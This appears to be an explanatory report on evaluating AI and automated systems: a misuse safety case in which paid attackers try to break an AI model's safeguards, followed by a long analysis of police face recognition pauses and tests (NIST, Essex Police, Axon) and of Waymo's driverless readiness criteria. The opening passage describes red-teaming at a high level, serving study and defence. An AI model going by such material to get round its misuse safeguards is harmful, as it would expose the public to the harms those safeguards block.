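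Even the 1.5% figure applies only to people like the first thousand users, and a cautious developer picks its first customers because they are unlikely to cause trouble. If a bank's security team behaves well, that is little evidence that anonymous subscribers will. The absence of reports is stronger evidence once many ordinary users have had access, particularly if the developer has staged some misuse itself and confirmed that its monitors catch it.

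### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests, then pays attackers to get the assistant to answer them and records how long they take. It uses those times to estimate how many novices would persist, and so how much risk the assistant adds.

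Measuring how much effort it takes to break a model is more informative than recording whether anyone succeeded. Testers might break one model in two hours and another in six months, and the second would deter far more people.

The argument depends on assumptions that outsiders can dispute. For example, the paid attackers must be at least as capable and motivated as the novices, and the model must behave in tests as it does in use. More people will attack the model after its release, so the developer keeps testing and forecasts the risk a month ahead. This leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

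The weakest part is probably the estimate of how long novices would persist, which relies on expert judgment. The example also covers only people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the same problem for misuse testing in general, noting that automated tests, expert attacks and trials comparing people with and without a model make different assumptions about the attacker. If students gain little from a model in a trial, the model could still help a trained chemist.

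## What ended the pauses on police face recognition declared in 2019 to 2021?

Most of the companies' pauses have not formally ended. Axon ruled out face matching on its cameras in 2019, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from police face recognition in the same week of June 2020, and Meta shut down Facebook's system for recognizing people in photos in 2021. Amazon's pause was still in its service terms in May 2026, and Congress has never passed the national law that Microsoft said it was waiting for. By contrast, Virginia and New Orleans loosened their legal restrictions in 2022, Virginia only eight months after its near-ban took effect.

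### The evidence behind the pauses

The best-known evidence came from a study that did not test face recognition at all. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which gave them many women and a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

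| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap between the two groups. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and a wide range of skin tones. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They expected higher error rates on everyday photos, since politicians pose for official portraits in good light.

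But labeling someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. A recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with no built-in categories such as "male". Gender Shades gave good reason to look for similar disparities in face recognition, but it could not show how often these systems would give police the wrong name.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, measured that more directly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. The researchers kept each algorithm's match threshold the same for everyone, as real systems do. Most academic studies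 had instead compared groups at equal false positive rates, which hides any difference in false positives.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. The largest disparities were therefore in the kind of error that can lead police to an innocent person. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. According to the summary by Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face*, African American women had higher false positive rates when NIST searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots.

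Search algorithms from several developers, however, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. One of them, from NEC, was the most accurate in the study on many measures. The results supported choosing software carefully more than rejecting all of it. The researchers also used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, which left a large gap for police purposes.

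Neither study tested Rekognition, the Amazon product at the center of the public argument. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested it in 2018, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about one in twenty, to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the match threshold too low (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). This was a reasonable criticism of the test, since a stricter setting would have produced fewer false matches, but a police department could also set the threshold too low.

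### What NIST tests show now

Leading algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with later pictures. Algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search picture was a full profile taken ten years later.

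Grother says face search now succeeds every time if the police use a recent, leading algorithm, the person is in the database, and the photographs are of reasonable quality and not taken too many years apart. Even then there are exceptions, such as twins.

Error rates still differ between groups. Grother showed results for one algorithm that compares pairs of photographs. It mistook two men aged 20 to 35 for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were from Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were from Ghana. The gap can be larger in searches of a database. One chart gave a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, against about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. These results are for particular algorithms, and others do better. Better cameras will not remove such gaps, which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says occur even in excellent photographs, for instance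 because developers trained the software on too few faces from a group.

Investigators also often set the match threshold to zero, so that the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent, however good the software is. Its false positive rate is then 100% for every group, and the reviewer has to reject all 50 to avoid a false match. That is hard, because people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers and a search of millions of faces is likely to find someone who looks very like the culprit. Grother gave the examples of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after false matches.

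### Three companies and three promises

The three companies' announcements sounded alike but committed them to different things.

| Company | What it held back | From whom | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" face recognition | All customers | No stated condition |
| Amazon | Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations | Police departments | One year at first; no stated condition since May 2021 |
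| Microsoft | Sales it said it was not making | US police | A national law |

IBM made the broadest promise. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would leave the general-purpose face recognition business. Microsoft's promise changed the least in practice. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling the technology to police (Michigan Public, 2020), so it gave up only possible future sales.

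Political change explains the timing of all three decisions better than new evidence does. Gender Shades was more than two years old, and the NIST study had been out for six months. A police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd on May 25, and protests had spread across the country. Krishna's letter also called for police reform. Campaigners and investors had been pressing Amazon for years, and shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on May 27. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now who credits that pressure for the decision. Responding to pressure doesn't make a decision wrong, but these pauses were not purely technical judgments, and there was little reason to expect technical findings alone to end them.

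Amazon never said which rules from Congress would be enough. A bill from House Democrats would have limited federal agencies' use of face recognition and kept it off police body cameras, but it did not become law. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice," leaving it with no end date.

### Project Tyr and the edges of Amazon's pause

In January 2024, reporters noticed that the Justice Department had added an FBI project to its public list of AI projects. Project Tyr, then in its "initiation" phase, would use Amazon's Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. FedScoop asked Amazon and the department whether the FBI could use face recognition through the project, but neither made this clear (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*).

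Amazon replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the pause. It pointed out that Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces, and said that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating the pause. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covered federal agencies, Amazon gave the same statement.

The wording of the pause makes that question important. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sets out the rule in its service terms of May 2026. They bar "police departments" from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. The preceding section of the same document gives rules for "law enforcement agencies" that do use it in criminal investigations:

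- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification in a way that could affect a person's civil liberties.
- The agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition.
- It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency.

These rules would have no purpose if the pause covered every law enforcement agency, though they may be left over from before June 2020. On a plain reading, the terms let an agency that investigates crimes use the feature if it is not a "police department", and the FBI seems to be such an agency. The terms even offer an FBI statement as a model for telling the public. Amazon may therefore have been right that Project Tyr did not breach the pause, either because the FBI was not comparing faces or because the pause did not apply to it.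 The second explanation would not reassure people who took the 2020 announcement to mean that Amazon would keep face recognition from law enforcement.

Other disputes concern the limits of the promise. A former employee alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon said it had kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. The pause also applies only to Amazon's own software. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails in which AWS staff promoted other companies' products to police departments, including face tracking from Veritone. This is consistent with the pause as written, but it means Amazon can earn money from police face tracking while its own product is paused.

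IBM also relied on the wording of its promise. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had agreed to build a system for Britain's Home Office that would match faces as well as fingerprints for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because it was not offering a general-purpose product or supporting mass surveillance. Microsoft instead added a restriction in 2024, barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Microsoft's original condition for ending its pause, a national law, has not been met.

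### Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorized it. In March 2022 lawmakers voted to lift the ban. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that police could now use the technology to help identify a person they reasonably suspected of a crime, among other purposes. The technology could not have improved much in the eight months between the ban and the vote. The reversal was less abrupt than it looks because the first law already allowed the legislature to authorize particular uses later.

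The new law also added a test for the software, which the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) describes as the first of its kind in any state. The trade group gives the requirement as "98% accuracy," but the statute is more specific. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022), NIST must have evaluated the software, and the software must have scored "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant set of images. It must also show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

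A true positive rate doesn't measure false positives. Suppose Virginia police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in half of them. Software that meets the 98% standard finds 490 of those 500 people. In the other 500 searches, the software could return an innocent person once or every time, and its true positive rate would still be 98%. A developer can also raise the true positive rate by lowering the match threshold, but this produces more false matches.

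The equal-performance requirement could fill part of this gap, since NIST found the largest disparities in false positives. But the clause doesn't specify which errors to compare or how small a "minimal" variation must be. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics, so Virginia's purchasing office has to make that judgment when it approves software. The minimum score is also low by current standards. Software that just meets it misses 2% of the people it should find, about 13 times NEC's rate in 2024.

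Other parts of the law may do more to protect people. Officers need reasonable suspicion before they search for a suspect, which rules out searching for everyone in a crowd. Police departments must publish figures on their use of face recognition each year. The legislature also ordered a state review, published as the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). The rules for campus police were set to expire on July 1, 2026 (Code of Virginia, 2022), so the review came in time to inform a decision about renewing them.

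New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in July 2022, amid concern about violent crime. The new ordinance let detectives request a search for a particular suspect in a serious case, while still prohibiting use of the technology for general surveillance. But in May 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network run by a nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been scanning passers-by and sending live alerts to officers' phones when it recognized someone on a watchlist. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April.

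The New Orleans case supports the Axon board's worry that police would get a tool for one purpose and use it for another. The council had judged that the risk was worth taking to search for a suspect, but not that it was worth taking to watch everyone who walked down a street. City rules and a supplier's terms offer little protection if a private group can run the software and pass the results to the police.

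### Would better accuracy have been enough?

Police have a good argument for using face recognition. Software is far better than people at matching strangers' faces, especially when people are tired or in a hurry, and by Grother's estimate a person can remember only about 5,000 faces. Without a search, detectives may have to rely on a witness's memory or compare photographs themselves, and both methods can also lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Amazon accepted part of this argument from the start, since it exempted groups such as Marinus Analytics, which works with the police to rescue trafficking victims. If officers treat a match only as a lead and look for other evidence, most false matches will only waste their time.

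This argument becomes stronger as the software improves. So does the main civil-liberties argument, which better test scores therefore could not have answered. When Amazon announced its pause, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future predicted that the company would spend the year improving Rekognition's accuracy, "making it even more effective as an Orwellian surveillance tool," and then lobby for weak rules. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU welcomed the pause but said that the threat to civil liberties would not disappear in a year.

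Campaigners did use errors as evidence, though, and the ACLU's most memorable finding was about false matches. This was fair, because errors that fall mainly on Black people are a civil-rights problem in their own right. But like the Axon board's emphasis on accuracy, it had the drawback of suggesting that a better score would resolve the objection. Virginia's law partly took that approach by making a better score a condition of approval, although it also limited what police could search for.

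Amazon and Microsoft both asked for legislation and never made a better score their stated condition for resuming sales, so it would have been inconsistent for either to resume because its software had improved. Asking for legislation was sensible, since a supplier has little control over what police do with a match. But it left the decision to Congress, which has not acted, and even a weak law might have satisfied the condition.

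Virginia wrote rules for police use of face recognition in 2022, but Amazon's pause makes no exception for states with such rules, so Amazon may not have considered state rules enough to meet its own condition. Rekognition might not have qualified in Virginia anyway, because the state requires a NIST evaluation and NIST confirmed to FedScoop that Amazon had not submitted its algorithms. Police in Virginia and elsewhere had plenty of other suppliers, since 99 developers had entered NIST's 2019 test. The pauses therefore probably did more to remove three well-known companies from the market than to limit police access to face recognition.

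## How were tests used to reopen face recognition at Axon and Essex Police?

Axon and Essex Police, a force in south-east England, each put face recognition on hold and later returned to it. Axon published no test results when it returned, while Essex had conflicting results from two independent tests. Both used software from Corsight AI, an Israeli supplier, so the Essex results are also relevant to the software Axon took to Edmonton.

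### Axon's reasons and its former board's conditions

In 2019, Axon's ethics board asked for far greater accuracy, equal performance across groups and an open democratic decision in each jurisdiction. The Policing Project's summary adds that companies should base face recognition products on evidence of their benefits. When Smith announced Axon's return in December 2025, he gave four reasons: the technology was more accurate, oversight was clearer, police wanted the technology, and the public generally supported it.

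The claim about accuracy addresses the board's main condition, and it is plausible because leading algorithms now do very well on good photographs. But the board was worried about body cameras, which film moving faces at odd angles and in bad light. Smith gave no error rates for body-camera footage or for different groups of people. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect every such system and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals," which is close to the board's original complaint. Axon can reasonably say that it needs a field trial to measure the problem, but then it has to run the trial before claiming that the cameras are accurate enough.

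Smith did not say which oversight rules had become clearer. The European Union had banned real-time face scanning by police except for serious crimes, while the Trump administration was trying to stop US states from regulating AI. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that the Home Office had that same month described its own rules as a "patchwork" that was hard to understand. None of this amounts to the open local decision the board had asked for.

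Police demand had not changed, since by Smith's own account police agencies already wanted the technology in 2019, when Axon turned them down. Demand is also weak evidence of benefit. The police leaders Smith cites call face recognition a "game-changer" for investigations, but searching for a suspect's photograph after a crime is a different use from scanning faces with an officer's camera on patrol.

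The polls are no better as evidence. Smith reports that 78% of US adults think face recognition could help find missing people and 74% think it could help solve crimes faster. Someone could believe both and still not want every officer to wear a camera that uses it. He also cites a British poll in which 84% thought the police already used face recognition, which doesn't show whether they approved.

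The same board members never reconsidered the question together, because Friedman and seven others resigned in 2022 over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Smith now relies on a different advisory council. Some of his commitments answer the old board's worries about misuse. Axon will discard faces that don't resemble anyone on the list, and a person will review every possible match. But each police force will choose its own list, so a force could start with dangerous fugitives and later add people wanted for minor offenses.

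### The Edmonton trial

The trial's main watchlist held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or a risk of escape. A second list added 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. About 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight, and the police planned to end the trial at the end of December. The software searched for matches when an officer switched the camera to active recording, which officers were supposed to do only on a call or during an investigation. The officers received no alerts, and trained reviewers checked the possible matches later.

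A "critical fault" then stopped the matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial. The police asked for three more weeks in January, but Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* could not establish whether they got the extension.

The police and Alberta's privacy commissioner also disagreed about whether the trial needed approval. The commissioner's office received the police's privacy assessment on December 2, the day Axon and the police announced the trial, and warned that it had not approved the project. The police replied that the law required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for permission. They may be right about the law, but the assessment arrived too late for the commissioner's office to influence the trial's design. The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objection,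 reasoning that it was only a test. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the trial had no legal basis, which the police commission's chair disputes.

Friedman did not oppose a pilot in principle, but he told the Associated Press that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He said the decision was not for police agencies alone and "certainly not" for vendors. In a statement to the AP, Axon promised that a person would review every match and said the testing was partly meant to find out what training and oversight those reviewers need. Human review may limit the harm from wrong matches, but it is not evidence that the software makes fewer of them. Friedman wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations from the testing, and he wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since 2019.

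Withholding alerts from officers was a sensible precaution, but it was still hard to measure how often the software missed a listed person, because the police would need to know who was in front of the camera. Officers often learn the names of people they deal with, but not of bystanders. And the lists covered about 7,000 people in a city of more than a million, so 50 officers might have met few of them in a month.

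As of April 2026, the police were still expected to report on the trial before taking any further step. That report could support Smith's claim about accuracy only if it gives separate error rates for different groups. Axon had declined to name the software's maker, which turned out to be Corsight. Essex Police had stopped using Corsight's software more than three months before the cameras went live in Edmonton.

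### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police began regularly using live face recognition in August 2024. Cameras on police vans scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of about 2,000 people. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) that the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing of its own.

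In its early impact assessment, the force had promised to use a match threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equal across groups. That figure came from tests of another company's algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from NEC might correspond to 0.5 or 0.8 from Corsight, and the NEC tests could not show which Corsight setting was fair. The force ran every deployment at 55 on a scale of 100 instead of using the promised figure.

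In the force's revised *Equality impact assessment*, Ashby, Housego and Jennings (2026) accept that each threshold is specific to its software. They also describe a two-day trial in July 2024, in which police officers walked past the cameras and a threshold of 45 produced no false alerts. The force then chose 55 to be more cautious. That was a reasonable precaution, but a small trial with no errors gives very little evidence about who would be affected by later errors.

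In August 2025 the system flagged three wrong people in nine days:

- On August 18, the watchlist photograph was a tiny file that the system should have rejected.
- On August 23, the photograph was better and the match scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The two people looked alike.
- On August 26, the photograph was a large file showing a missing child in profile. The match scored 75.46.

Essex stopped its deployments that day. It already had the results of a University of Cambridge test, which found that the software recognized Black people on the watchlist more often than white people. Ashby and colleagues connect the pause with both the false alerts and the Cambridge results, while the force's public statement in March 2026 mentioned only possible bias. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information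 Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites potential risks of both inaccuracy and bias. The date of the pause suggests that the false alerts were at least the immediate trigger.

Corsight and the force then changed the settings. The system now searches for a passer-by's face only if it is at least 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These changes address the first August error well but do less about the third, because a stranger in a large, clear photograph scored far above any threshold the force was considering. Essex Police nevertheless tell the public that poor-quality images caused all the false alerts, which fits the August 26 case only if a profile view counts as poor quality.

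### Why one test found 89% and the other 50.7%

The government's National Physical Laboratory also tested Corsight's software. Its results, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), look much better than Cambridge's.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Corsight Apollo 4 | Corsight; no version in the force's summary |
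| Match threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Participants | 401 extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Setting | Recorded street video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Live police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Listed people found | 89.3% | 50.7% |

The match threshold cannot explain the gap, since it was the same in both tests. In the laboratory's test, raising it from a lenient 45 to a strict 63 reduced the share of people found from 94% to 83%, so a different threshold would not have mattered enough anyway. The size of the watchlist doesn't explain the gap either, because a longer list makes the task slightly harder and the laboratory's had 180,000 photographs, about 90 times as many as Essex usually uses. A difference in software version could have contributed.

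The conditions are the most likely explanation. The laboratory's video came from bright summer days. Its participants had posed for custody-style photographs on the day they walked past the cameras, and the organizers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Cambridge's actors walked past working police vans in winter, in a test designed to resemble an ordinary deployment. Even in the laboratory's test, the share of participants found varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. If light and camera position can change the share by nine percentage points between two sunny days in London, they could plausibly change it by much more between July and February.

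Nobody seems to have established the cause, though. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in Essex, told the force to bring the two teams together and ask them why their results differed. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's explanation of the tests, describes the software as performing "at a high level" in both studies and doesn't mention that in one of them the software found only about half of the people it was meant to find.

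The laboratory's test is better for comparing products, because it reused the video from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Cambridge's test is more relevant for predicting how a van will perform in Essex, although it covered only one town at one time of year.

### Unequal matches and unequal false alarms

In both tests, the software recognized Black men most often. In the laboratory's test, it recognized 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the white men. Cambridge found that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the list walked past, the system would recognize about ten more of the Black people, and that it recognized men more often than women.

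The laboratory's result is best read as weak evidence for the same pattern that Cambridge found, although news reports presented the two tests as contradictory because only Cambridge called its difference statistically significant. A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small to be sure. The laboratory compared six groups defined by race and sex, and found that differences as large as those it saw could easily arise by chance. Taken alone, the gap between Black and white men is about three times the margin of uncertainty that the laboratory's figures imply, which would normally count as significant. But picking out the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results makes such a gap easier to find. More of the Black participants also attended on the day with the best recognition rate, which probably exaggerated the difference.

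An unequal rate of correct matches means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. Enforcement then falls more heavily on Black people even when equal numbers from each group are wanted, though it harms no innocent people and some people will see nothing wrong with it. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation" (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The force replied in part that its records of alerts, stops and arrests showed no disparity. Those records could not show this disparity because they leave out the people the system missed. The force also doesn't routinely record the racial makeup of its watchlists.

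False alarms affect people who are not on the list at all, and here the evidence is thinner. At the threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, all caused by three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. That is too few to compare groups. At lower thresholds there were more errors, and a clear pattern:

| Match threshold | Black men found | White men found | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white women |
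|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.33% | 0% |

These false alert rates are for the list of 180,000 photographs, and the laboratory expects them to be about a hundred times lower with a list of 1,800. It judged the software "equitable" at a setting of 55 because it found no significant difference there, and the force has repeated that word. A stricter setting makes false alerts rare for everyone, but the differences at 50 and below suggest that the few that remain would still fall mostly on Black people, especially Black women.

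The Cambridge researchers recorded six false alerts, four of them involving Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 3% of the time, but they may not have been, since one person can set off several alerts. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive," according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Ashby and colleagues summarize the same study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification at a setting of 55. Both statements could be true if some of the errors occurred at lower settings, but the summary leaves out the researchers' warning.

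Lowering the threshold would reduce one kind of inequality but increase the other. Cambridge suggested a setting below 55, which would find more people. On the laboratory's figures, a setting of 45 would narrow the gap between Black and white men from eight points to five, but it would also multiply false alerts for Black women by six. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He thought that even 51 might not be worthwhile, because it would find 1.7% more of the listed people but raise the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points.

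That second number is for the list of 180,000. For Essex's list of about 2,000, the laboratory's scaling method gives roughly 2.6 extra false alerts per 100,000 faces. But few wanted people walk past the vans, so finding 1.7% more of them would add less than one correct alert per 100,000 faces. Taylor's advice therefore still looks sound, though the margin is narrower than in his figures. Essex kept the threshold at 55.

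### Four false alerts in 2.6 million faces

By February 2026 Essex Police had recorded 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces seen, 350 alerts and 120 arrests. Four of the alerts were false, which is about 1% of alerts and one for about every 647,000 faces. National guidance suggests that false alerts should stay below one in 1,000 faces in most cases, which would have allowed Essex almost 2,600. The force had far fewer, but the comparison also shows that the standard is lenient for a system that scans crowds.

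The figures are better than the laboratory's test would predict. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,800, which implies about 45 false alerts in Essex. That estimate is based on only seven errors, so it could be several times too high. The people on the test's watchlist were also more diverse than those on Essex's are likely to be. Another possible explanation is that the vans' cameras often capture faces too poorly to match with anyone, which would reduce both false and correct alerts. This would fit Cambridge's finding that the system missed half of the people it should have found.

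The force's figures can't settle this because they don't include the number of people the system missed. While making its 350 alerts, the system would have missed about 40 listed people if it finds 89% of them, or about 340 if it finds 50.7%. Four errors are also too few to show whether false alerts fall equally on different groups. The average doesn't show that three of the four errors came within nine days, after a year with only one.

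Both Essex and Axon rely on human review. A trained officer is supposed to compare the two faces before anyone approaches the person. But in at least three of the four cases, officers approached or stopped the wrong person, so the review had failed to catch the mistake.

The force's figures are inconsistent. Its website gives the same four false alerts and 76 deployments as the impact assessment, but puts the number of faces at "more than 108,000," about a twenty-fourth of the assessment's figure. The website also equates a false alert rate of less than 0.2% with one in 57,000, when 0.2% is one in 500.

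### The return in April 2026

In March 2026 Essex Police announced that it had revised its policies and was ready to resume using face recognition. It now reviews its alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. Corsight, the supplier, had told the force that it had reduced the racial gap in correct matches and was working on further improvements. The only evidence of that reduction is Corsight's own statement. The force says both independent tests took place in the first half of 2025, before the pause, so they may not apply to the updated software. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for keeping the threshold at 55 than for the update having worked.

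Deployments restarted in April. By late July the force had carried out 22 of them and scanned 353,000 faces, leading to 173 alerts and 57 arrests without a false match, according to a Corsight announcement described in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The old system would probably have had an equally good record. At its earlier rate of one false alert per 647,000 faces, the chance of seeing none in 353,000 is about 58%. One of the undated deployment records on the force's website in June lists an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alerts. If that deployment came after the restart, officers wrongly stopped someone even though the software had made no recorded mistake.

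Neither test shows whether face recognition has the benefits the Axon board asked about. Big Brother Watch (2026) points out that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Catching a wanted person is a benefit even if the crime rate stays the same, and Corsight says the force could not have made as many stops by its older methods. To test that claim, someone would have to compare the number of stops made using the vans with the number made by equally many officers looking for the same people without them.

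## How do self-driving companies decide to remove the human driver?

Essex Police relied on trained officers to catch the software's mistakes. Google tried a similar safeguard in its self-driving cars in 2012 but found that people soon stopped watching the road. It therefore decided to build a car that could drive without human supervision.

### Google's abandoned driver-assistance product

In the fall of 2012, Google asked employees from outside its self-driving project to use its Lexus test cars on their commutes. They drove onto the freeway and turned on the software once they had settled into a lane. Google told them to watch the road the whole time, and they signed forms promising to do so. They also knew a camera was filming them.

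Volunteers who tested Google's autopilot feature liked it, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). One said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But another turned around at 65 miles per hour to look for his laptop on the back seat. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reports that others slept or put on makeup. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, said this inattention was the reason for dropping features that required a driver to take over in danger.

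A distracted driver needs time to take back control. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds. The driver must also work out what is happening before choosing what to do.

Better software can make the human driver less attentive. A driver who has to help every few miles has a reason to stay alert, but one who is needed once in 10,000 miles may go a year without seeing any point in watching, and then have seconds to prevent a crash. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but suspected this was as hard as making the car drive itself. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

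The test was informal, and Google published no figures on how often people looked away. Still, it showed that a signed promise and a camera were not enough to keep even the company's own staff watching the road.

### "Absence of unreasonable risk"

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, so the developer needs another way to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo described its approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which it released before opening its driverless service in Phoenix. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria the company now uses.

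The phrase in their title is how carmakers and regulators usually define safety. It allows for some crashes, but requires the remaining risk to stay within limits the company set in advance. Waymo judges that risk for a particular combination of software, hardware, vehicle and service. It also specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it approves the car to drive, called the operational design domain. It repeats the review before major changes, such as a new city or vehicle, so a car can be ready for rain in Phoenix but not for fog in San Francisco.

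| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the ways that faults, design gaps or foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and reduced the risks that exceed its targets |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the car passes a test for each written requirement, and what risk remains where it does not |
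| Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids or softens a crash when another road user creates the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Whether the expected crash rate, at each level of severity, compares well with that of human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops or slows improperly, or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Whether the car obeys traffic law in tests and on the road |
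| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Whether the tests cover the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and how the car performs in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each known bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether managers have approved a response to every remaining risk above "very low", and resolved it on time |
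| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers after release and suspend the service if necessary |

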